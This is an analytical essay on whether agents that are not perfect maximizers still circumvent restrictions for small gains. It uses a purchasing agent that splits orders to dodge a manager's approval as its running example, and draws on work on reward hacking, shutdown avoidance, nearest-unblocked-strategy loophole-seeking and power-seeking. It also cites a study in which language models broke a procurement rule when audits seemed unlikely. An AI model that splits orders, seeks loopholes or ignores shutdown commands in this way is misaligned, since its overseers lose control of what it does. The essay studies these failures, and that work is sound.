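# Do agents that fall short of perfect maximization still circumvent restrictions for small gains?

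## The problem: a restriction, a small gain and an agent that takes the best option

People who use AI agents usually place restrictions on what the agents may do. An agent that buys supplies for a company may have to ask a manager before it spends more than a set sum, and an agent that writes software may have to leave the live database alone. An agent circumvents a restriction when it defeats the restriction's purpose, which it can often do while obeying the wording.

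Much of the theory about why agents would circumvent restrictions concerns an idealized agent, the maximizer, which always takes an option with the highest score. If circumventing a restriction raises the score, a maximizer does it, however small the gain. Real agents fall short of the maximum because they run out of time, overlook options and misjudge the odds. Whether this makes them safer depends a good deal on why they fall short. An agent that is content with almost the best result, for example, might not bother to circumvent a restriction for a small gain.

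### Expected utility and its proxies

The score in question is usually expected utility. In the standard theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lays out, a utility function gives every consequence a number, higher for the consequences the agent prefers, and a probability function gives the chance of each. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities, each multiplied by its probability:

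EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

Suppose the designers of a purchasing agent assign 1 to an order that arrives on time and 0 to one that arrives late. A plan with a 90% chance of arriving on time then scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.900. Under the theory, the agent should take an option with the highest score.

The designers care about more than punctuality. They would not want the agent to buy from a fraudster who delivers promptly. But the agent works from the score they wrote down, and this proxy utility may omit things that matter to them. Harm that it omits is a hidden cost. The rewards that developers use to train language models have the same weakness. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025), a mathematical study of how rewards determine behaviour, describes them as noisy approximations of human preferences or as hand-written rules.

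### A spending limit

Suppose the purchasing agent has a spending limit of $5,000 and needs a manager's approval for any larger order. The company needs $8,000 worth of equipment. The agent's best compliant plan is to submit the order and wait for approval, which scores 0.900. It could instead place two orders of $4,000 each, neither of which needs approval. This plan scores 0.903 because avoiding the wait slightly raises the chance of on-time delivery. The gain, written δ, is the score of the best circumventing option minus the score of the best compliant one, which is 0.003 in this example.

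Human buyers in the same job split an order in 1 decision out of 10,000. They know the manager is there to catch duplicate orders and padded invoices. A split order escapes that check, and the company would put the harm at 10, on the scale where a punctual delivery is worth 1. The proxy utility leaves this harm out. With the harm included, the split is worth 0.903 − 10 = −9.097. At the human rate of splitting, the harm averages 0.001 per decision. A maximizer facing these options splits every time, so it causes a harm of 10 per decision, ten thousand times the human average, to gain 0.003 in proxy utility.

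This trick is old. The US Army's purchase card rules prohibit it under *Split Purchases*, where they define it as intentionally breaking down a known requirement to stay within a purchase limit.

Now let the score of the split vary slightly while the compliant plan stays at 0.900.

| Score of the split | Gain (δ) | Best available score | How often a maximizer splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.899 | −0.001 | 0.900 | Never |
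| 0.900 | 0 | 0.900 | Depends on how it breaks ties |
| 0.901 | +0.001 | 0.901 | Every time |
| 0.903 | +0.003 | 0.903 | Every time |

The best available score barely changes from row to row, but the agent goes from complying perfectly to not complying at all. Xu proves that this pattern is general. If the rewards change by at most some small amount, the values of the options under optimal play change by at most a fixed multiple of that amount, but the choice among the options can change abruptly. Where two actions tie for best, a bonus of any size for one of them makes it the only best action, and the agent must take it. Choosing randomly between tied options does not smooth the jump. With two options, the probability of choosing the favoured one rises from one half to one as soon as the bonus breaks the tie.

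This is awkward for a designer because only the sign of δ matters to a maximizer. If the split scored 0.899 during testing, the agent would never split an order, but slightly faster delivery from a supplier could then make it split every large one. Any restriction that lowers the agent's score leaves room for a positive δ, because a workaround only has to recover part of the loss.

### Searching for a way around

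A designer who catches the agent splitting orders will naturally forbid it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first AI alignment researchers, argued in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, a page on the online encyclopedia Arbital, that this kind of fix tends to fail. Options that resemble the forbidden one still score well for the same reason, so the agent is likely to choose one that falls just outside the ban.

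His example is an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. As it grows more capable, it thinks of giving people heroin, and the programmers add a penalty of 100 to any event in which the AI administers heroin. It switches to cocaine. They penalize every drug on the prohibited list, and it starts planning research into a new one. When they find a category broad enough to cover all psychoactive drugs, it considers building a separate machine to administer them, then paying humans to do it, then running an advertising campaign so that people take heroin voluntarily. After one more penalty, the AI goes back to taking out the garbage and seems to be working as intended until it becomes too capable for anyone to edit against its will. Then it notices that it could alter human brains to produce their own opiates.

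The purchasing agent would work around bans in a similar way. If the designers ban two orders to one supplier on one day, it uses two suppliers. If they ban that too, it spreads the orders over a week or has another department's agent place half. The Army's *Split Purchases* lists almost these same cases, presumably because people had tried them. It also gives an example in which the orders alone don't show whether a purchase was split, which makes a precise ban hard to write. A cardholder buys $6,000 of goods on Monday and $5,000 more from the same vendor on Wednesday. This is legitimate if the second request came in on Wednesday, but it is a split if the cardholder knew the whole requirement on Monday and it exceeded the limit.

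Yudkowsky gave three preconditions for the argument. First, the agent has to choose by consequences, or run some other search that would find a similar option once its preferred one is banned. Second, the domain has to be too rich for anyone to list every option near the forbidden one. A designer who bans the centre square in tic-tac-toe can check that no other square does the same job, but has no hope of doing this in purchasing or pharmacology. Third, the designers must lack an exact definition of what they value. Chess is complicated, but a chess program doesn't need endless patches because a win is exactly defined. The purchasing agent meets all three conditions.

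The problem does not require malice. An earlier version of the page, still in the edit history on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of this discussion, rules out any hidden wish for the forbidden thing. The agent splits orders because that option comes next in its ranking, not because it likes splitting them.

The evidence that this happens outside thought experiments is modest. Arbital gives the example of people who, when a law closes one loophole, move to the nearest legal alternative, but cautions that law-abiding humans are poor analogies for algorithms. A commenter on the post *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* gives the example of Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that devised strategies for a naval wargame and several times found a similar one after the rules changed.

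The post, which its author has since partly disowned, discusses whether an agent could learn the general rule behind a series of bans. After "no white vases" and "no blue vases", a cleaning robot might learn not to break any vases. One commenter thought neural networks were likely to manage this, since they tend to fit the simplest rule first, and a rule about vases is simpler than a list of colours. Another replied that the simplest rule can also be the wrong one. If people reward a machine by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" is a simpler rule than what they meant to reward. Such learning probably leaves fewer gaps, but it improves the proxy without changing how the agent maximizes it, so the agent will still exploit any remaining gap for any positive δ.

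Yudkowsky's own answer was to avoid building an AI that searches for ways around its restrictions. Under Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle*, the operators of an advanced AI should never, by design, come into conflict with it. If a plan depends on the AI looking for a way out and finding none, the designers are relying on their own ability to foresee what it might find, and the AI may search better than they do. Even if it found nothing, they could hardly be confident that it never would. Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* describes two ways to avoid such a search. Designers can direct the AI, so that it wants the right thing and its success does no harm, or limit it, so that it does no thinking in areas where nobody has yet aligned it. Opposing it with walls and locks is a fallback, like the containment shell of a nuclear power plant, which engineers build even though they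 don't intend the plant to melt down.

For the purchasing agent, direction would mean a score that includes the hidden cost of 10. A limited agent would never consider dividing an order. Software that rejects suspicious pairs of orders is opposition, and so is the spending limit if the agent treats it only as an obstacle.

Yudkowsky describes following the principle in general as a major open problem. A capable enough agent searching for ways to fetch coffee also searches for ways to avoid shutdown, because it can't fetch coffee while it is off. If the designers add a term to the utility function for having a shutdown button, the agent wants the button to exist but not to be pressed.

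### Whether anyone would build a maximizer

In the comments on Arbital's page about the nearest unblocked strategy, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepted most of the argument but drew a different conclusion. He took it as an argument against systems that maximize an explicit goal minus ad hoc penalties for bad solutions. Such systems looked "totally doomed" to him, for this reason and many others, and he thought it unlikely that anyone would end up building one. In his view, people who want something they cannot define explicitly will have to build a system that does not maximize an explicit definition. He was not sure that he and Yudkowsky disagreed about anything.

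Yudkowsky replied by suggesting that he and Christiano disagreed about whether advanced agents will be consequentialists or "take the maximum of anything over a rich space". He expected that they would, and supposed that Christiano would say no and cite approval agents, which choose actions according to what an overseer would approve of. Yudkowsky was ready to bet that these agents would also take a maximum somewhere once someone spelled out their architecture. He also said he would edit the page to note that the problem arises from "bounded maximizing" as well, so the agent need not be a perfect maximizer.

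Current agents provide some evidence for each view. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) set up twelve language models as purchasing assistants in a simulated company and instructed them to be cost-conscious. The prompt also required purchases over $1,000 to go to vendors with a particular environmental certificate, but set no penalty for breaking this rule. The cheapest certified vendor charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so an agent that maximized savings would have ignored the rule. Ten of the twelve models obeyed it every time, which so far fits Christiano's view. The prompt was then changed to say that audits were unlikely and the fine was $2,400. This made breaking the rule slightly less profitable in expectation, yet compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for Gemma 4 31B, while five models stayed at 100%.

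The saving in that experiment was nearly half the price, so the results provide little evidence about small gains. The models did fall well short of maximizing. This protected the rule under one wording, but for some models it mostly failed to do so under another.

No person or machine can be a perfect maximizer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes as having complete information about its options, perfect foresight and the means to solve whatever optimization problem results. In the 1950s, the economist Herbert Simon proposed replacing this ideal with something that limited creatures could achieve. The statistician Leonard Savage gave the example of someone who must bet on a remote digit of π. The ideal would require them to compute the digit, even if the computing cost more than the prize. Similarly, an agent that uses its own resources for computing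 has a reason to stop early. The post *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* observes that such an agent can maximize expected utility and still search only mildly for strategies, because searching uses up resources that it values.

But when an agent falls short because it stops early, its stopping point has nothing to do with the spending limit. The agent may miss the split order, or it may find the split first and miss the best compliant plan, and cheaper computing will change what it finds. Agents designed to accept a "good enough" plan can also fall short in ways unrelated to the limit. In the discussion of *Aligned AI Needs Slack*, a post in favour of such agents, a commenter objected that an AI of this kind has "no incentive" to trick its creators but no incentive not to either, so everything depends on an unspecified piece of code that picks among the acceptable options. Other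 designs specify how the agent falls short. The quantilizer, for example, which Arbital's *Mild optimization* presents as possible progress on the problem, picks at random from the better-scoring part of a reference distribution, such as the choices human buyers make.

Suppose two purchasing agents both submit the $8,000 order for approval and score 0.900, when splitting the order would have scored 0.903. The first agent ran out of time before it thought of splitting. The second thought of it, but was built in a way that makes it split orders only as often as human buyers do. Their records are identical. Does falling short by 0.003 protect the spending limit in both cases, or only in the second?

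## Step one: compare the gain with the agent's tolerance

Both of those purchasing agents fall 0.003 short of the best available score, so we can't distinguish them by that number. But we can use it to check whether an agent has room to comply. An agent that must come within 0.001 of the best score can't wait for the manager. One that accepts anything within 0.01 could either wait or split the order.

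### When the agent must circumvent, and when it may

An option is ε-optimal if its expected utility is at most ε (epsilon) below that of the best available option:

EU(option) ≥ EU(best option) − ε

Here ε is the agent's tolerance, and the options that pass the test form its near-optimal set. A maximizer has a tolerance of zero. The definition also works for policies, which are rules for what to do in every situation the agent might meet. A policy can include randomness, such as a 10% chance of splitting each large order. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) treats a policy as near-optimal if its expected total reward is at most ε below that of the best policy.

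Let K be the score of the best circumventing option and C the score of the best compliant one, so the gain δ is K − C. If δ is greater than the agent's tolerance ε, the best available score is K, and the agent must choose an option that scores at least K − ε. The best compliant option scores K − δ, which is too low. The near-optimal set therefore contains no compliant option, and the agent must circumvent the restriction.

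If δ is between zero and ε, the best available score is still K, but the best compliant option scores K − δ, which meets the required K − ε. The near-optimal set therefore contains at least one compliant option and at least one that circumvents the restriction, and the definition doesn't determine which the agent takes.

When δ is slightly negative, compliance scores best, but a tolerant agent may still circumvent the restriction if doing so lowers its score by no more than ε. The definition rules out circumvention only when δ is below −ε.

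In the running example, the compliant plan scores 0.900 and splitting the order scores 0.903. With ε = 0.001, the agent needs at least 0.902, so it must split the order. With ε = 0.01, it needs only 0.893, so either plan is good enough. The table also covers three other scores for the split.

| Score of the split | Gain (δ) | Maximizer | Agent with ε = 0.001 | Agent with ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
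| 0.880 | −0.020 | Complies | Complies | Complies |
| 0.899 | −0.001 | Complies | May do either | May do either |
| 0.903 | +0.003 | Splits | Splits | May do either |
| 0.920 | +0.020 | Splits | Splits | Splits |

With the larger tolerance, the agent no longer has to split the order when splitting scores 0.903. The drawback of tolerance appears in the row above, where the maximizer reliably complies and both tolerant agents might not. δ depends on the best workaround available, including any that nobody has thought of yet. If a workaround that scored 0.911 became available, the agent with ε = 0.01 would need a score of at least 0.901. The compliant plan would no longer be good enough, and the agent would have to circumvent the limit, either with the new workaround or by splitting the order.

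All this assumes that the agent picks one option outright. If it may randomize, and only its average score has to be within ε of the maximum, then with ε = 0.001 it can comply up to a third of the time, because giving up 0.003 in a third of cases lowers the average by 0.001. Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2002), in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*, give the example of a player choosing between an action with a payoff of 2 and one with a payoff of 1. Taking the worse action with probability ε lowers the average payoff by only ε, so the definition allows it, although the action itself is far from optimal.

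### Rare situations

Averaging creates a larger gap when the agent meets many different situations. Suppose one situation arises with probability p, and the best and worst things the agent could do there differ in utility by R. Its choice there changes its average utility by at most p × R. If p × R is no greater than ε, an agent that behaves optimally everywhere else can do anything in that situation and remain ε-optimal.

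Suppose only 1 order in 200 exceeds the spending limit, and the company judges the agent by its average score over all orders. Scores run from 0 to 1, so the worst handling of large orders lowers the average by only 1/200, or 0.005. An agent with ε = 0.01 could split every large order or never place any of them. An agent with ε = 0.001 could give up 0.2 on each large order, since 0.2 × 0.005 = 0.001. It could wait for the manager, split the order, or use a supplier whose chance of delivering on time is 20 percentage points worse. In effect, the agent's tolerance in a situation of probability p is as high as ε/p.

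The economist David Levine describes the same ambiguity in his book *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* A player who falls short by ε may earn slightly less than she could all the time, or a lot less once in a while. The occasional large shortfall is the worry for restrictions, since many are meant for rare situations. If an agent receives a shutdown command in 1 task out of 10,000, ignoring it every time changes the average score by at most 0.0001.

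One fix is to apply the tolerance at each choice. Mailath and his co-authors distinguish an ex ante test, which measures the shortfall from the start of a game, from a contemporaneous test, which measures it when the player acts. Under the contemporaneous test, the agent cannot concentrate its tolerance on large orders. But it then has a tolerance of exactly ε on each one, so with ε = 0.001 it must again split them.

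### Which utility the tolerance refers to

So far the tolerance has applied to the proxy utility. If the designers could write down their full utility, including the hidden cost of 10, the split would score −9.097, which is 9.997 below the compliant plan. An agent that picks one option outright would then never split an order under either tolerance. An agent that randomizes could split with probability at most ε/9.997.

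| Tolerance | How often it may split if ε applies to the proxy | How often it may split if ε applies to the full utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | At least 2 times in 3 | At most about 1 time in 10,000 |
| 0.01 | Any rate from never to always | At most about 1 time in 1,000 |

ε-optimality for the full utility rules out any breach whose expected harm exceeds its expected gain by more than ε. This protection is sometimes loose. For example, human buyers split 1 order in 10,000, but an agent with a tolerance of 0.01 could split orders ten times as often. ε-optimality for the proxy gives no such protection, because a harm that the proxy omits doesn't count against the tolerance.

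Skalse and his colleagues prove that a proxy is generally not a reliable guide even within the near-optimal set, which already excludes the worst policies. They call a proxy hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy score and lowers the true one. Among all the near-optimal policies for a given ε above zero, a proxy that scores any policies differently is unhackable only if it ranks them exactly as the true utility does. For example, if the purchasing agent goes from never splitting large orders to splitting 1 in 100, its proxy score rises from 0.90000 to 0.90003 and its full utility falls from 0.900 to about 0.800. Both policies are well within 0.01 of the best proxy score.

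The result depends on the agent having a continuous range of policies. If the designers restrict it to a finite list of policies, some imperfect but unhackable proxy usually exists. The corrected theorem in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) excludes lists whose policies all lie on one line when plotted by how often they lead to each action in each situation. Policies that differ only in how often they split orders lie on one line, so a finite list of them would not help. Skalse and his colleagues add that a hackable proxy does not guarantee hacking, since an agent may never come across the harmful change.

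### A proxy that is slightly wrong everywhere

A proxy can also be inaccurate without leaving out anything large. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) calculates how much a maximizer loses if its utility is off by at most ε at each step. Here ε is the error in the utility, and the resulting loss is a tolerance.

Their agent receives a utility between 0 and 1 at every step, and later utilities count for less. A utility received n steps ahead is multiplied by γⁿ, where the discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a utility received 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% of its value. The highest discounted total the agent can collect is 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ is 0.99.

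The agent is provably 2ε/(1 − γ)-optimal for the correct utility. Under any fixed policy, an error of at most ε per step changes the total utility by at most ε/(1 − γ). The agent may undervalue the best policy by that much and overvalue an inferior policy by the same amount, so it can prefer the inferior one even when the true difference between them is as large as 2ε/(1 − γ).

No smaller bound holds in every case. Suppose one action is truly worth 1 per step and another 1 − 2ε, but the agent's utility function values both at 1 − ε. The agent is then indifferent between them and may take the worse action forever, losing 2ε at every step. With ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the total loss is 0.2 out of a possible 100. If the agent also falls short of maximizing its own utility, and cannot modify itself, that shortfall adds to the loss.

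Errors in the agent's beliefs can cause much larger losses. If its predicted probabilities are off by up to 0.001 at each step, the corresponding bound with γ = 0.99 is about 18 out of 100, and the true worst case is at least half of that. In the example behind this result, a single bad event destroys all later utility, so small errors in estimating its probability accumulate.

The important condition for restrictions is that the utility must be within ε of the correct one at every step, whatever has happened before, and not just on average. The purchasing agent's proxy is exactly right for unsplit orders but wrong by 10 for split ones. The full utility ranges from −10, for a split order that arrives late, to 1, so rescaling it to run from 0 to 1 makes the error 10/11, or about 0.91. The bound on the loss is then about 1.8/(1 − γ), which is more than the agent could possibly lose, so it guarantees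 nothing.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) tries to build the restrictions into the agent's utility from the start. The utility has separate terms for deferring to a human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth and avoiding irreversible effects, followed by a term for the task. Nayebi sets the weights so that no gain on the task can outweigh a safety failure. In the single-step version, the probability of a failure is at most a constant times ε, and the constant shrinks as the designer widens the margins between the weights. The reasoning is the same as for the purchasing agent. If every failure lowers utility by at least some margin, an agent with a small tolerance can fail only rarely.

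But Nayebi's ε includes four times the largest error in the learned utility, so a single large omission undoes this guarantee too. His multi-step version also requires the margins to exceed a quantity that grows with γ, and his ordering of the weights makes this possible only if γ is below 1/9. Such an agent would value a result one step ahead less than a ninth as much as an immediate one, which rules out most useful planning.

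### How far near-optimal behaviour can stray

A small loss in score can accompany a large change in behaviour even when the score is smooth. Suppose the purchasing agent also chooses when to place an order, and its score falls by 0.0001 times the square of the number of days by which it misses the best date. With a tolerance of 0.01, the agent can miss by 10 days. If the tolerance is ten times tighter, at 0.001, it can still miss by just over 3 days. Near a smooth maximum the score falls with the square of the distance, so an agent with tolerance ε can stray a distance proportional to √ε. If the company also pays for storage by the day and the proxy omits this, the storage bill grows in proportion to the number of days.

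The economists George Akerlof and Janet Yellen used this reasoning in 1985 to explain business cycles. A firm that keeps its price fixed when demand shifts, which they called near-rational, loses very little because small errors near the top of its profit curve hardly affect profit. If many firms do this, the economy's output can change far more than any firm's loss would suggest. *Demand Disturbances and Aggregate Fluctuations* extends the point to competitive markets. In a fully classical economy, a rise in demand changes prices but not output. If some firms follow the near-rational policy of hiring and producing more when demand rises, output fluctuates as well.

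Under the square-root rule, the size of the deviation at least depends on the tolerance, but this isn't true of a yes-or-no choice such as splitting an order. Obeying the limit and defeating it differ by 0.003 in proxy score and by nearly 10 in full utility.

Tolerance can also allow better behaviour. The economist Roy Radner showed this in *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives* (1980), a study of firms that compete for a fixed number of periods. Mailath and his co-authors reduce his argument to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other loses 1.

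When both players know which round is the last, exact optimizers never cooperate. Defecting is the better choice in the last round whatever happened before, so cooperating in the second-to-last round earns no later reward, and the players defect there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Now suppose both players have a tolerance of 0.01, measured at the start of the game, and a discount factor of 0.99. Each cooperates until the other defects and then defects for good. A player's best response is to defect only in the last round, which gains 1. In a game of 460 rounds, that gain is worth slightly less than 0.01 at the start, so cooperation is ε-optimal for both players. It earns each of them about 198 in discounted payoff. Defecting in every round is also ε-optimal but earns them nothing.

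Cooperation survives here for the same reason that behavior in rare situations is left unconstrained, which is that the gain from deviating counts for little when measured at the start. The last round is certain to come, but it is too far away for the gain from defecting in it to count for much. The contemporaneous test measures that gain when the player defects, at which point it is 1, and with any tolerance below 1 both players must defect in every round.

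*Approximate perfect equilibria in finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with asymmetric players* (Parilina, Pisareva and Zaccour, 2026) studies a more forgiving strategy for players who differ in patience and in how much they gain by defecting. Under this strategy, a player punishes the other's first defection for a limited time, after which cooperation can resume, and more than one length of punishment may work.

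The cooperation that tolerance permits is also not always good for everyone. Radner's players were firms that cooperated by forming a cartel. His model has equilibria with cartels of any given duration if the industry lasts long enough relative to the number of firms.

Levine complains that approximate equilibrium makes too many predictions. His example is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. In experiments, players fell short of their best responses by an average of $0.99 per game. A tolerance of that size is compatible both with half the proposers offering $5.00 and with all of them offering $0.05.

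## Step two: find what picks among the good-enough options

Levine's complaint applies to the purchasing agent too, since a tolerance of 0.01 allows it either to wait for the manager or to split the order. Whatever in the agent's design determines which one it does is its selection rule. The designers may have written this rule deliberately, or it may be an accident of how the software searches for plans.

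Suppose the agent has 20 plans that score within 0.01 of the best. Five obey the spending limit, for instance by asking for approval by phone instead of email. The other 15 split the order in various ways.

### Satisficing

The best-known way of settling for less than the best is satisficing. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon gave the example of someone selling a house who considers $15,000 an acceptable price. If offers arrive one at a time and the seller must accept or refuse each before hearing the next, the seller takes the first acceptable offer, even if a later buyer might have paid $25,000. In his Nobel lecture, Simon (1978) described the general rule. The decision maker forms an aspiration about how good an option to find, searches until an option meets it, and then chooses that option.

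A satisficer's threshold is fixed, whereas an ε-optimal agent's threshold moves with the best available option. A fixed threshold sometimes helps. For example, a satisficing purchasing agent that accepts any plan scoring at least 0.893 can still wait for the manager when a workaround scoring 0.911 becomes available, but an agent with a tolerance of 0.01 cannot. This works only if the threshold stays fixed, and Simon noted that people's aspirations rise when good options are plentiful and fall when they are scarce. If a run of quick deliveries taught the satisficer to expect 0.902, waiting for approval would no longer be good enough.

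The threshold may also be too high from the start. *Rationality within Reason* (Schmidtz, 1992) distinguishes satisficing from moderation, which concerns how much someone wants. A person determined to be a millionaire by thirty can still be a satisficer.

Even a low threshold doesn't exclude extreme plans. In Arbital's article on mild optimization, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that has to paint one car pink. Its utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A maximizer would keep working after the first car to raise its probability of success from 0.999 to 0.9999. An AI that accepts any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95 may stop after one car, but it may also choose a plan with a 0.99999999 chance of success, whatever that plan does to the rest of the world, or turn itself into a maximizer.

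Yudkowsky adds that at many steps in an AI's reasoning, taking the highest-ranking solution would be as easy as taking a random high-ranking one. A programmer could make the software take the highest-ranking one without noticing. If the purchasing software discards every plan below 0.893, sorts the rest by score and returns the first, it splits every large order, as a maximizer would.

Simon's satisficer takes the first acceptable option it finds, so critics are a little unfair to him when they complain that a satisficer's behaviour is undefined until someone adds a selection rule. But Simon acknowledged that his procedure doesn't guarantee a unique choice, and some later definitions keep his threshold without the search. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) defines a satisficer as an agent that picks at random among all options that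 reach its threshold.

### Choosing at random

If the agent is equally likely to choose any acceptable plan, its chance of circumventing the restriction is the share of acceptable plans that do so. With 15 such plans out of 20, the chance is 75%. If each split causes a hidden harm of 10, the agent causes an average harm of 7.5 per large order, compared with 10 for a maximizer and 0.001 for human buyers.

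The share depends on how finely the software distinguishes between plans. Splitting $8,000 into two permitted orders works if the first is anywhere between $3,000 and $5,000. Suppose all such splits score well enough and the agent still has five compliant plans.

| Order sizes the software considers | Ways to split | Chance of splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Multiples of $500 | 5 | 50% |
| Multiples of $100 | 21 | 81% |
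| Whole dollars | 2,001 | 99.8% |

The purchase and the restriction are the same in every row. A workaround with many trivial variants crowds out a compliant plan with few. For the same reason, raising the tolerance helps if the extra plans mostly comply and hurts if they are mostly workarounds.

### Taking the first plan, or the best one so far

Schmidtz illustrates satisficing with a cafeteria. A customer who wants a balanced and reasonably tasty meal walks along the line and takes the first one that qualifies, so the order of the dishes determines what she eats.

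Software also searches in some order, and it often examines only a small fraction of the options. Simon estimated that a sequence of 16 chess moves allows about 10²⁴ variations. By looking for clearly winning positions and checking only the moves that led towards them, he could examine fewer than 100. The final choice then depends mostly on how those few variations are selected.

If the purchasing agent examines its 20 plans in random order and takes the first that is good enough, it again splits 75% of large orders. If it tries the simplest plans first, it may split nearly all of them, because splitting only requires filling in two forms, while waiting for approval involves another person. If it always starts with the company's standard procedure, which is to wait for approval, it never splits an order as long as waiting scores at least 0.893. But if the manager goes on holiday and the score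 for waiting drops to 0.850, the agent moves on to the next plan on its list, which may be to split the order.

An agent that runs out of time usually takes the best plan it has found so far. Suppose it examines plans at random, 1 in 1,000 of the plans it could think of is a split, and splits score higher than everything else.

| Plans examined | Chance of splitting |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
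| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | More than 99.9% |

This agent is fairly safe on a slow computer and behaves like a maximizer on a fast one.

Other agents stop because they judge that more searching isn't worth the effort, which Schmidtz describes as a subtler kind of optimizing. Suppose the agent has already found the compliant plan, at 0.900, and another round of search has a 20% chance of turning up the split, at 0.903. The expected improvement is 0.2 × 0.003 = 0.0006. If the agent counts the effort of that round as a loss of 0.001, it stops and waits for the manager. Here the small gain does protect the restriction. But the agent would keep searching if that loss were halved, and an agent that has already split one order knows the trick and doesn't need to search for it.

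### Making mistakes

An agent can also fall short because it misjudges its options. Suppose it has two plans, a compliant one that scores 0.900 and a split. It misjudges each score by a random amount and takes the plan that looks better. The table assumes that the errors are independent and follow a bell curve.

| Typical error (standard deviation) | Chance of splitting if the split scores 0.903 | Chance of splitting if the split scores 0.899 |
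|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| 0.001 | 98% | 24% |
| 0.01 | 58% | 47% |
| 0.1 | 51% | 50% |

Errors in rating plans make the agent less likely to split an order when splitting would benefit it, but more likely when it wouldn't. They never bias the agent towards compliance, because it is as likely to overrate a split as to underrate it. As the errors grow, the chance of splitting approaches 50% if there are as many splits as compliant plans, and 75% if there are 15 splits and 5 compliant plans.

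Researchers often model such an agent with the Boltzmann rule, which makes the probability of each option proportional to e^(score/T), where the "temperature" T sets how random the choice is. At T = 0.01, a split that scores 0.903 is about 1.35 times (e^0.3) as likely to be chosen as a compliant plan that scores 0.900. If all 15 splits and all 5 compliant plans have these scores, the agent splits 80% of its large orders, which is slightly worse than the 75% it would split by choosing at random.

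The proxy itself can also contain errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a proxy that equals the true goal plus a random error. If the errors follow a bell curve, choosing high-scoring options does little harm. If very large errors are common enough that they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, a higher score tends to mean a worse result among the highest-scoring options. The purchasing agent's proxy is closer to this second case, since it is exactly right for most plans and off by 10 for the rest. An agent that chooses only among plans near the top is therefore choosing where the score is least reliable.

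### Rules that follow the number of options

The rules so far share a weakness that has to do with counting, though they look different. Earlier work by Alexander Turner and others showed that most reward functions give an optimal agent a reason to stay alive and keep its options open. Turner and Tadepalli proved that similar tendencies hold for many agents that are far from optimal.

They use the video game Pac-Man as an example. Pac-Man can go left, where a ghost kills him at once, or right, where he can reach a cherry or an apple. The example covers all six ways of assigning the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to the ghost, the cherry and the apple. The table shows how likely Pac-Man is to survive under four decision rules. The Boltzmann agent has a temperature of 1, and the satisficer picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3.

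| Utility of the ghost | Number of assignments | Maximizer | Utility minimizer | Boltzmann agent | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 100% | 0% | Nearly 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 2 | 100% | 100% | 99.3% | 50% |
| 10 | 2 | 0% | 100% | 0.7% | 50% |

The maximizer survives under four of the six assignments. So does an agent that minimizes utility, since it dies only when death is the worst outcome. The Boltzmann agent very probably survives under four as well. The satisficer favours survival under two and is indifferent under the other four, according to Turner and Tadepalli's own numbers, although one of their captions says it favours survival under four.

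The paper explains these results by a property called retargetability. A rule is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever it favours the first set, swapping some of the utilities makes it favour the second. Suppose the ghost is worth 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, so a maximizing Pac-Man runs into the ghost and dies. If the ghost swaps utilities with the cherry, he goes for the cherry, and if it swaps with the apple, he goes for the apple. Each assignment of utilities that favours death can be matched in this way with two that favour survival. No two assignments that favour death share a match, so those that favour survival must be at least twice as common.

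More generally, if the larger set contains n copies of the smaller one, at least n times as many assignments favour the larger set as favour the smaller. This holds for every rule that depends only on the options' expected utilities, such as taking the best of several random draws. It even holds for quantilizing if the base distribution gives every option the same probability. The theorem doesn't cover a rule that always runs into the ghost, or an agent that always asks the manager, whatever the scores.

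In the table, each rule gives Pac-Man an average survival chance of two thirds, the share of outcomes in which he survives. These rules distinguish outcomes only by their utilities, so when we average over all assignments of utility, only the number of outcomes on each side affects the result. The purchasing agent has 15 ways to split an order and 5 ways to comply. At least three times as many assignments lead it to favour splitting as lead it to favour complying, whether it maximizes, satisfices or takes the best of a few random plans.

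But the theorem counts assignments and does not give the probability that any one agent will circumvent a restriction. The purchasing agent has a single proxy utility, which its designers chose for a reason. If that utility ranked a compliant plan first, a maximizer would always comply, however many splits there were. And if 15 of the 20 plans complied, most assignments would instead favour compliance.

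Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that they haven't proved anyone will build AI that seeks power, but their result is still a good reason not to rely on suboptimality by itself. If the available options make a maximizer tend towards circumvention under most of the utility functions it might have, switching to another rule that depends only on expected utility won't remove that tendency.

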